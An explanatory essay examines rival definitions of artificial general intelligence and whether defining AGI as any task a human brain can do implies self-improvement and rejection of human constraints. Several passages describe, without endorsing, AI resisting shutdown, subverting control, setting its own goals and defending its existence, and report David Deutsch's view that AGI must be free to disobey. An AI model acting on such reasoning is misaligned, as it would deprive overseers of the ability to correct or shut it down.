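# Defining AGI as Any Task a Human Brain Can Perform, and Whether That Implies Self-Improvement and Rejection of Constraints

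## The definition and the conclusions drawn from it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. A cognitive task is one done by thinking, such as proving a theorem or translating a contract, rather than one that needs a body, such as laying bricks. "General" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which does one job or a few, such as playing chess. Google's definition, which TechRadar quoted in *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026), describes a machine that can "understand or learn" any intellectual task a human can, and adds that such AI aims to mimic the abilities of the human brain. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives a looser common definition in its briefing *AGI*: human level or better across "the vast majority" of cognitive tasks.

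Some people reason that if AGI can by definition do anything a human brain does, it can also work on improving itself, set its own aims and refuse the limits people place on it. How much of this the term implies has become a practical question. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. A listener could take them to mean either a program competent at a very wide range of tasks or a machine that sets its own aims and refuses human limits.

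### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud (1997) made an early, and perhaps the first, use of the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he considered how new technologies would affect arms races. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He wrote that these systems need not copy the brain's design, be conscious, or have any competence beyond what their application requires. The jobs he gave as examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data, and planning a battle.

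These machines worried Gubrud largely because they would obey. People get tired, make mistakes and resist senseless wars, whereas a war machine with computers in place of brains could go into action "without delay or resistance". He also reported the opposite fear, in connection with the writer Vernor Vinge's idea of a technological singularity. Human-level AI systems could work as engineers on their own improvement, and an explosion of intelligence would follow. Gubrud reported that some people argued machines would then inevitably escape human control. His paper uses the same definition of AGI for both the machines that obey and the machines that escape control.

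The phrase spread only after other people had coined it again. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "artificial general intelligence". Somebody showed Goertzel the 1997 paper a few years later. He has doubts about the word "general", since every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

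Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of AGI, quoted in TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?*, includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems". Both definitions therefore include some autonomy from the start. If AGI is defined only as the ability to perform any task a human brain can, the claim that it would be autonomous needs a separate argument.

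### The inference, step by step

Written out, the reasoning from the task definition to the alarming conclusion goes like this:

1. AGI can do whatever a human brain can do.
2. Human brains do AI research, choose goals and refuse orders.
3. So AGI can do AI research, choose goals and refuse orders.
4. So AGI will improve itself and reject the constraints that people place on it.

The definition covers only tasks, but the opening premise widens it to everything a brain does. Brains also fall asleep, get bored and grieve, and nobody would infer from the definition that AGI will grieve. So the claim that AGI can do AI research, choose goals and refuse orders follows only if each of these is a task, meaning something that someone can assign and that can be done well or badly.

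AI research is a task, since companies pay people to do it and can tell good results from bad. METR's working definition of AGI includes complex projects that last for months, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, lists original cutting-edge research and running a company among the things AGI could do.

The definition covers only part of choosing goals. A manager can ask for a list of worthwhile aims with reasons for each, and AGI could by definition write that list as well as a person could. But adopting one of those aims as one's own, unasked, is not a task anyone can assign. The definition also covers the thinking that goes into refusing an order, such as noticing that the order is unlawful, working out the consequences and wording the reply. However, a system that refuses certain orders because its developer told it to is following instructions, whereas the refusal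 that alarms people is one that nobody assigned.

Even if all of these count as tasks, the final conclusion does not follow, because it moves from what a system can do to what it will do. A system has an ability if it can do something when asked or when it tries. Its tendencies, meaning what it actually does, also depend on its training, instructions and situation. Almost every adult can lie, for example, yet a bookkeeper may go for years without telling a lie at work. To predict whether she will lie tomorrow, one would ask about her character, her debts and the next audit, and hardly at all about her ability to lie.

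The ability to refuse orders can do harm even if it is seldom used. A bookkeeper needs an auditor because she is able to lie, and her honesty depends on habit, incentives or checks. Similarly, if AGI can refuse orders, people can't assume it is incapable of doing so and have to rely on its training and on outside controls. Even rare refusals may be too many if there are many machines. Gubrud pointed out that only manufacturing capacity would limit how many copies people could make, and a lapse that is rare in one bookkeeper happens daily among a million.

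METR separates ability from tendency when it describes the risks. It says AGI would have an "expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals", including malicious ones, and that systems running large corporate, military or government functions could misuse their power for sabotage "if misaligned with human intent". The task definition gives no reason to expect that misalignment, so anyone who infers what AGI will do from what it can do has to supply one.

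### Senses of self-improvement and kinds of constraint

The conclusion is also several conclusions at once, because "improve itself" can mean quite different things.

*Learning* is the mildest form of self-improvement, in which a system gets better through experience, as a student does. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Jerome Glenn, who heads the futures think tank the Millennium Project, gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against a copy of itself, with no data other than the rules. AlphaZero is narrow AI, and it improved within a training process that people had set up. Self-improvement in this sense doesn't require general intelligence or looser human control.

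*Self-modification* means that a system changes its own code, goals or weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The comparison with the brain does little to show that AGI could do this. People learn and do AI research, but they don't directly edit the wiring of their own brains, so self-modification is not obviously something a human brain can do. AGI could do it for a different reason: it is software that can program, so it could rewrite its own files if it had access to them. At first, the people who run it decide whether it has that access.

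*AI research on successors* means that a system helps to design and train the next one. The first system may stay the same while its successor is more able, so "self" is a loose word here. This sense of self-improvement fits the task definition best, and it requires no disobedience, since a laboratory can order the work. An AGI could therefore improve its successors for years while keeping to every limit, or break a limit without improving anything.

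None of this settles how far the improvement would go. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, but J. S. Hall, writing on programs that improve themselves, argues that unlimited improvement doesn't follow logically. If human intelligence can, given enough time, create an AI that is its equal, then that AI could create an equal too, but Hall writes that there is "no logical implication" that either can go on improving without bound. Not everyone who expects AI to go well beyond the human level bases that expectation on self-improvement. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists four pathways from AGI to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks): larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement,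 in which each improved system helps to build a better one.

"Constraint" also needs a careful definition. People limit AI systems by giving them instructions, by fixing a permitted scope (these files, this network, this budget) and by keeping the ability to shut them down. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covered all three in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill they introduced that September. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes cases where a system behaves contrary to instructions, operates beyond the scope its operators intended, or subverts shutdown mechanisms.

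Their definition is wide enough to include plain mistakes. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder has acted contrary to its instructions, but it has hardly rejected them. For the inference to hold, rejection must mean that the system has registered the limit and acts against it anyway. A refusal can also comply with a constraint, as when a chatbot follows its developer's rules by declining a user's order to explain how to build a bomb. Counting refusals or breaches therefore does not by itself measure rejection.

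### Who holds which part

The full argument, from the task definition to the rejection of constraints, is hard to find in the work of any one named author, but its parts are common.

The physicist Stephen Hawking came closest to drawing both conclusions from this definition. In *LCFI Launch* (2016), a speech at the opening of a Cambridge research centre, he saw "no deep difference between what can be achieved by a biological brain" and by a computer, and concluded that computers can in theory emulate human intelligence. That is roughly the opening premise. At the same event, the NZ Herald reported, he warned that AI "could develop a will of its own that is in conflict with ours". On another occasion he had said that full artificial intelligence "would take off on its own, and re-design itself", as reproduced in Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking*.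 Together these remarks amount to something like the full inference, but they come from separate occasions, and Hawking was firmer about the redesign ("would") than about the conflict of wills ("could").

Glenn accepts only the self-improvement half of the conclusion for AGI. He expects AGI to rewrite its own code and get steadily smarter, but its goals "are set by humans". In his scheme, only artificial superintelligence sets its own goals, and it might emerge from AGI almost at once, after years, or never. The Millennium Project's briefing sheet on governing AGI (2024) makes the same distinction. Glenn also wants developers to build AGI with an off-switch that it cannot disable, which would make little sense if he thought AGI rejected constraints by definition.

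Other writers link self-improvement and the rejection of constraints more closely, though still as possibilities. A paper on the Lifeboat Foundation's website describes "autonomous goal formation beyond direct human control" as a possibility once advanced systems can rewrite their own code. An essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance*, lists among the existential risks of AGI that it could act beyond human oversight and evolve its own objectives.

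American legislators disagree about whether human-level breadth is enough to worry about. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal define artificial superintelligence by a set of conditions that a system must meet together, or be easy to modify to meet: it works autonomously for long stretches, it matches or exceeds human performance across most domains or tasks, and it has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control. They would not have needed to list the other conditions if they had thought that breadth implied them. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar require only that a system match human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, so their ban would cover AGI whether or not it tended to improve itself or reject constraints. Supporting such a ban therefore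 does not require believing that AGI would have those tendencies.

People disagree about whether this definition implies self-improvement and rejection of constraints. One view is that AGI could improve itself, because AI research is among the tasks it can do. A stronger claim, which the physicist David Deutsch defends, is that AGI must be free to choose its goals and to disobey, since a mind without that freedom would not be general. Others argue that a system pursuing almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal once off. Still others deny that generality requires autonomy, and argue that a machine could do every cognitive task a human can and still act only when asked.

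## How “any task a human brain can perform” is read

Defining AGI by what people can do with their minds leaves so much open that two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that existing AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). In February, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Both define AGI in this way, and both were judging the same generation of models.

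### Which human, and how many of the tasks

Hassabis reads the definition more strictly than most. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him as saying that AGI is a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive abilities humans can", and that his definition has never changed. He has proposed an "Einstein test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Hardly anyone alive in 1911 could have done that, so Hassabis is comparing AI with the most exceptional people in a field. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he listed creativity and long-term planning among the abilities he has in mind, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. He added that finding the right question is much harder than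 solving a problem someone else has posed.

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel and is now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, starts with a lower bar, which he calls "minimal AGI". In Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he sets it at "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argues that a system below this bar would fail at things we expect of anyone, while a much higher bar would exclude many people we credit with general intelligence. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including new theories in physics and great symphonies.

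Hassabis's AGI is therefore close to Legg's full AGI, which matters when comparing their forecasts. According to The Decoder's summary of the podcast, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that. Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. If Hassabis still means the whole range of human cognition, he is much more optimistic than Legg, even though their forecasts look alike.

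Legg's standard is hard to meet, even though it covers only what people can typically do. He would give the system thousands of tests on which he knows how people typically score, and a single failure would rule it out. If it passed them all, a team with access to the system's internals would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he conceded that nobody will ever have a complete list of what people can do. If a determined search finds no gap, he would call the system AGI "for all practical purposes".

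Legg has also used a looser wording. In a post on X, he wrote of beating typical human performance on "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this "dramatically moves the goal posts", and in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* he thinks Legg has made AGI easier to reach. The standard can also become harder to meet. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads DeepMind's Gemini models, said he would probably have called the current models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years ago.

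In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks start from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Readers examined that phrase closely in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The comment compares such a system with one person at a time. Chen told Johnson, who writes for the university, that people wrongly expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, when "no individual human can do that".

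They look at three levels of evidence rather than a single test. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of program behind ChatGPT) reach the two lower levels, and that this is enough for general intelligence, since few people ever make a revolutionary breakthrough. In their view, Hassabis's Einstein test requires more than general intelligence.

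### What counts as doing a task

Legg says AGI needs continual learning, meaning the ability to acquire new skills over a long period of use. He gives the example of a new employee, who can do little of the job on her first day, which is acceptable if she learns it. Hassabis agrees, and complained in New Delhi that developers train a model and then freeze it before release. He had earlier told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that nobody had solved the problem yet.

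Chen and his co-authors are less troubled by slow learning. In a passage that a reader quoted at Daily Nous, they point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is a fair answer to the complaint that LLMs need enormous amounts of text, but it doesn't apply to a system that can't learn an unfamiliar game at all after its release. A frozen model with a very wide range of skills will count as AGI if the definition is based on what a system can do now, though a definition based on what it can learn may favor a model that knows far less.

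The length of the tasks also matters. Hassabis said in February 2026 that AI systems could handle short tasks but could not form coherent strategies spanning years, according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. If a list includes only one-hour tasks, a research project has to be split into hundreds of them, and a system could do each one well but still choose the next one badly. METR's working definition avoids this problem by including projects that last for months.

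The phrase "a human brain" also leaves it unclear whether the person may use tools or work with others. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody can train a neural network that way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, argued that when we infer intelligence from someone's answers, it matters that they are using a normal brain and "not cheating via phone". The *Nature* article, on the other hand, cites Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. A definition limited to what a brain can do unaided excludes most modern science, because teams with computers do it. Allowing people their usual tools and colleagues extends the definition to nearly everything that a company or a laboratory does.

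Readings also differ on how often a system may fail. Hassabis calls current systems "jagged intelligences" because they win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad yet can slip on elementary maths if someone words the question in a certain way. He says a truly general system wouldn't be so uneven. The *Nature* article counters that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. Both have a point, because tasks differ in how much error they tolerate. A columnist can get one fact in twenty wrong and keep her job, but a pharmacist can't. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* suggests that AGI should be able to perform work tasks as well as a person one might hire, so the acceptable error rate is whatever an employer would accept from a person.

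Johnson reports that the *Nature* article treats speed, efficiency and profitability as possible products of general intelligence, not as part of it. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested that the computing pioneer Alan Turing saw intelligence as behaviour that suits a range of circumstances, and that speed presumably counts on this view. A program that needed a century to translate a contract could technically do the task, but it would be no use to a client.

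### An invented example

Suppose that a hundred cognitive tasks make up the test. An invented system beats the median adult on 90 of them, experts on 60 and the best human on 25. Wherever it doesn't beat them, it does worse. Whether it is AGI depends on the reading:

| Reading | Tasks needed | Tasks passed | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks, against the median adult | 51 | 90 | Yes |
| Almost all tasks, against the median adult | No agreed number | 90 | Yes if 90 is enough, no if it takes 95 |
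| Every task, against the median adult (Legg's minimal AGI) | 100 | 90 | No |
| Most tasks, against experts | 51 | 60 | Yes |
| Almost all tasks, against experts | No agreed number | 60 | No |
| Every task, against the best human (Legg's full AGI; Hassabis's AGI, read strictly) | 100 | 25 | No |

The *Nature* article would probably count the system as AGI. It treats any exact threshold as arbitrary, and no person has ever beaten experts in 60 different fields. Legg would not count it, because it fails at ten things an ordinary adult can do. How much those failures matter depends on what they are. If one is counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram, which Legg gave in 2025 as a typical weakness, few employers would mind. If one is learning a new job over several weeks, the system can't properly fill most jobs. If it could learn all ten within a month, it would be AGI for anyone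 who counts what a system can learn as well as what it can already do.

The list of tasks can also be manipulated. Legg says current systems speak about 150 languages. If a system scored 90 out of 100, adding a hundred translation tasks that it does better than the median adult would raise its score to 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent, without any change to the system. Legg met a version of this problem in his early work on a mathematical measure of intelligence. The measure covered a vast range of possible environments, and the weight it gave each one depended on a choice that the mathematics didn't settle. He told Patel that this is one reason he now uses human intelligence in a human-like environment as his reference point.

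*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* comment, attributes the trouble to the idea of a human level. It describes human intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have reached it in one sense but not in another. Legg still thinks it is premature to declare that AGI has been achieved, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). The institute, a platform for essays on AGI that he directs with Hassabis and Google's James Manyika, opened in September 2026 with an essay that defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Constantin reports that the essay describes current systems as still failing at some basic tasks but predicts that developers will soon close the gaps.

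### The critics of the Nature comment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, would reject the scoring itself. They argue that a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, isolates narrow skills and leaves out real-world context. Companies also train their models on the benchmarks, or on synthetic data much like them. They cite medical studies in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing, yet became unstable when the conditions changed slightly. They also describe a comparison in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. The judgments often matched, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently.

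Their point about benchmarks is a good objection to any fixed list of tasks, but a weaker one to Legg's second stage, in which testers look for whatever the list missed. The news comparison also bears on the task definition, because judging when to hold back is a skill, and a system without it can't do everything a human brain can.

The critics go further and argue that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes, and so doesn't show intelligence. In a related objection, Vannacci (2026) writes in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we know LLMs produce their answers by statistical optimisation of the next piece of text, and that this explains what they do without assuming understanding. He may be right about understanding. But a task-based definition of AGI leaves the inner workings aside, except where they help to predict which tasks the system will fail, so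 the objection is a reason to choose another definition.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also claim to be defending the original meaning of the term, which they say included "autonomous goal-directed behavior". The history only partly supports them. Goertzel and Pennachin included autonomy in their definition, but Gubrud's 1997 paper described machines that do industrial and military work without delay or resistance.

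### Whether humans are general at all

Everyone in this dispute so far assumes that people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the whole idea of general intelligence was "complete BS", and Hassabis answered him on X, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun and three co-authors have since set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive and that we don't notice the rest. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess by human standards, but they say humans are bad at it by any objective measure, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better.

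They support this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, no method of solving problems is better than any other once you average over all possible problems. For example, a forecaster might see whether each of two days was wet or dry and have to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. The rule "tomorrow will be like today" is right in four of them, and the rule "tomorrow will be the opposite" is right in the other four. If all eight are equally likely, neither rule does better than a coin toss. The first rule does better in a place where wet spells last, but only because it suits that place.

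Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no AI can excel at every computable task, so a definition that demands this is useless. They add that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. They also conclude that specialized systems do better than general ones, so we should use different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

The theorem rules out a system that is best at everything. It is a much weaker argument against AGI as usually defined, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, and most possible problems have no pattern to learn. The tasks people do are a small and highly patterned subset. The point about specialists doesn't apply to AGI, since AGI only has to match people. A general system could be worse than DeepMind's specialised program AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and still be far better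 than any human.

The paper objects to definitions based on human abilities for a different reason. It argues that they are inconsistent because they call something specialised "general". This is an objection to the name, but the paper argues that names matter when they set the goal of a whole field. That argument has some merit, since a field that aims to copy people may neglect useful things that people can't do.

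The paper proposes replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), defined as AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", which can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't define which tasks count as useful. It measures SAI by how fast a system learns new skills. Although the paper argues against generality, SAI covers more tasks than AGI and requires better-than-human performance. However, SAI allows the system time to learn and doesn't require one system to do everything.

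Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but wrote that brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, so in theory such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

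His distinction is sound, and others at DeepMind use it too. The company's report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts human-level AGI and "Universal AI" at different points on one scale. The argument from Turing machines is weaker. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. An old laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. The invention of chess is better evidence, since it shows people doing well at things evolution can't have prepared them for. So human intelligence is broad but not universal, which is enough for a definition that uses people as the standard.

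### Where AI research, goal setting and refusal come in

The typical adult can't do AI research, so Legg's minimal AGI needn't be able to either. He says such an AGI wouldn't necessarily revolutionise the world, because the typical person isn't an Einstein. AI research is one of the required tasks if the comparison is with experts or the best human, and if tasks may last for months and people have their usual computers and colleagues. A reading that requires only most tasks could still leave it out.

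A system can also do AI research without being AGI. In the invented example, AI research could easily be among the 60 tasks at which the system beats experts, and Legg would still not call it AGI because it fails at ten ordinary tasks. He expects systems to reach professional level in coding and mathematics before they catch up elsewhere. The absence of AGI therefore shouldn't much reassure someone worried about self-improvement.

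Whether AGI must have its own goals depends partly on whether it is defined by "tasks" or "capabilities". A system that can perform any task must be able to propose goals, but it need not adopt one unasked. Hassabis sets a high bar for proposing goals, since he wants AGI to find the right scientific question. His requirement that AGI exhibit "all the cognitive abilities humans can" might also cover adopting them, although he doesn't mention this. The *Nature* article explicitly excludes that requirement, stating that "intelligence does not require autonomy" and comparing LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when people asked. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors, by contrast, count the lack of persistent goals among the reasons current systems aren't AGI.

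Even minimal AGI, the reading that leaves out AI research, includes the thinking behind a refusal, because almost any adult can refuse an order. If the standard is a person one might hire, the definition also covers expert research, but doing that work well includes keeping to the brief. An employer would want the system to turn down an illegal order and would count most other refusals as failures. Only a reading that covers everything any human mind can do includes AI research together with aims and refusals that nobody assigned. AGI in that sense could also take an order, keep a promise and accept being overruled, since people do those things.

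## Rival definitions of AGI and what each requires

Several definitions of AGI replace "any task a human brain can perform" with something easier to measure, such as paid work, speed of learning or scores on psychological tests. If the main definitions required a system to improve itself or choose its own goals, much of the inference from AGI to self-improvement and rejection of constraints would be true by definition. Some definitions do include part of this requirement, such as Anthony Aguirre's, which combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Demis Hassabis instead defines AGI by the full range of human cognitive abilities.

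### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, capability across many kinds of work and the ability to do that work without a person directing every action. A taxi driver has this kind of autonomy when she chooses the route to a passenger's destination. Similarly, a system could run a payroll department for a year without adopting any aim beyond paying people correctly.

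The charter's definition covers only "most" work, and very few of the world's workers do AI research, so a system could meet the definition and still be very bad at improving its successors.

An obvious way to test for AGI is to give the system jobs to do. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes two such proposals. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested measuring progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, would give a system $100,000 and see whether it could turn the money into $1 million over several months. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly went further and tied the term AGI to profits.

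Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If AI makes translation almost free, translation stops being a valuable part of the economy, and a system that excels at it moves further from AGI even though its abilities haven't changed. The charter's definition is sensible for predicting how AI will affect jobs, but a poor one for comparing systems built ten years apart.

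### Learning in unfamiliar environments

Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had supervised his doctorate, took a far more abstract approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They were defining intelligence in general, with no special place for the human level, and they described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

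π is the agent and μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so a complicated environment has a high K. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in a vast class of computable ones, and the total, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

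Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and 0.2 in the other two scores 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575. An all-rounder that earns 0.6 everywhere scores 0.525, so the specialist counts as more intelligent. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language that swapped the lengths of the first and third programs, the specialist would score only 0.275 and the all-rounder still 0.525. The arbitrary choice of language later led Legg to use human intelligence as his reference point.

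Nobody can calculate the real score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a related but practical test, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which measures how well an agent adapts across computer-generated interactive environments. The AGI Society lists it among the proposed tests of general intelligence.

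In the formula, the reward comes from outside the agent. The environment hands it out, like points in a video game, and the agent has no say in what earns points. An agent that decided the points were worthless and pursued something nobler would get a lower score. The formula doesn't require self-modification either. Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It learns from everything it observes, but the rule by which it makes decisions never changes. (It would also need infinite computing power, so nobody can build one.)

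In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. He argues against measuring skill itself because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand, Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

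ARC-AGI-3, the latest of his benchmarks, puts an agent into a game-like environment it has never seen, without instructions. The agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. The designers of each game have already fixed the goal, so the agent is inferring it rather than choosing its own. A new employee shows a similar skill when she works out what her boss wants without being told.

### Scales and test batteries

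In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. They rate how general a system is separately from how well it performs. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. An "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. They placed the ChatGPT of the time at "Emerging", the level below "Competent".

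It makes sense to separate generality from level of ability. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI really mean superintelligence. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

*Levels of AGI* also rates autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool that a person controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can choose a lower one. A hospital could use a Virtuoso system purely as a consultant, and the system would still be an AGI. Under this scheme, then, being an AGI does not imply that a system acts on its own.

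Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrowed from human intelligence testing instead. By their definition, an AGI has at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this precise they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistics on which mental abilities go together. It gave them ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of a total score, and 100 per cent means AGI:

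| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

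Many of the tests are easy for people. To test memory storage, for example, a tester might ask the system for the name of someone it "met" the day before. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, although it got full marks in mathematics.

The weights are the weakest part. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 per cent on speed and nothing on memory storage gets nine points from the two, and asks whether something that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one area makes up for failure in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would bring GPT-5's total to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 per cent overall could still suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing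 the whole profile along with the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues define related concepts separately from AGI, and these matter more than the weights for whether AGI implies self-improvement and rejection of constraints. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development on its own and produce markedly more advanced systems. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They write that such types can arrive before or after AGI. So an AI could meet their definition of AGI without being able to run AI research alone or protect itself from its owners, and a system that falls short of AGI could do either.

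They are less clear about whether AGI must act without being asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, finds that the structure of their definition excludes autonomous agency but that they never state whether performance on request is enough. One of the memory tests does require a system to apply learned information "unprompted", but that information is the user's own preferences and corrections.

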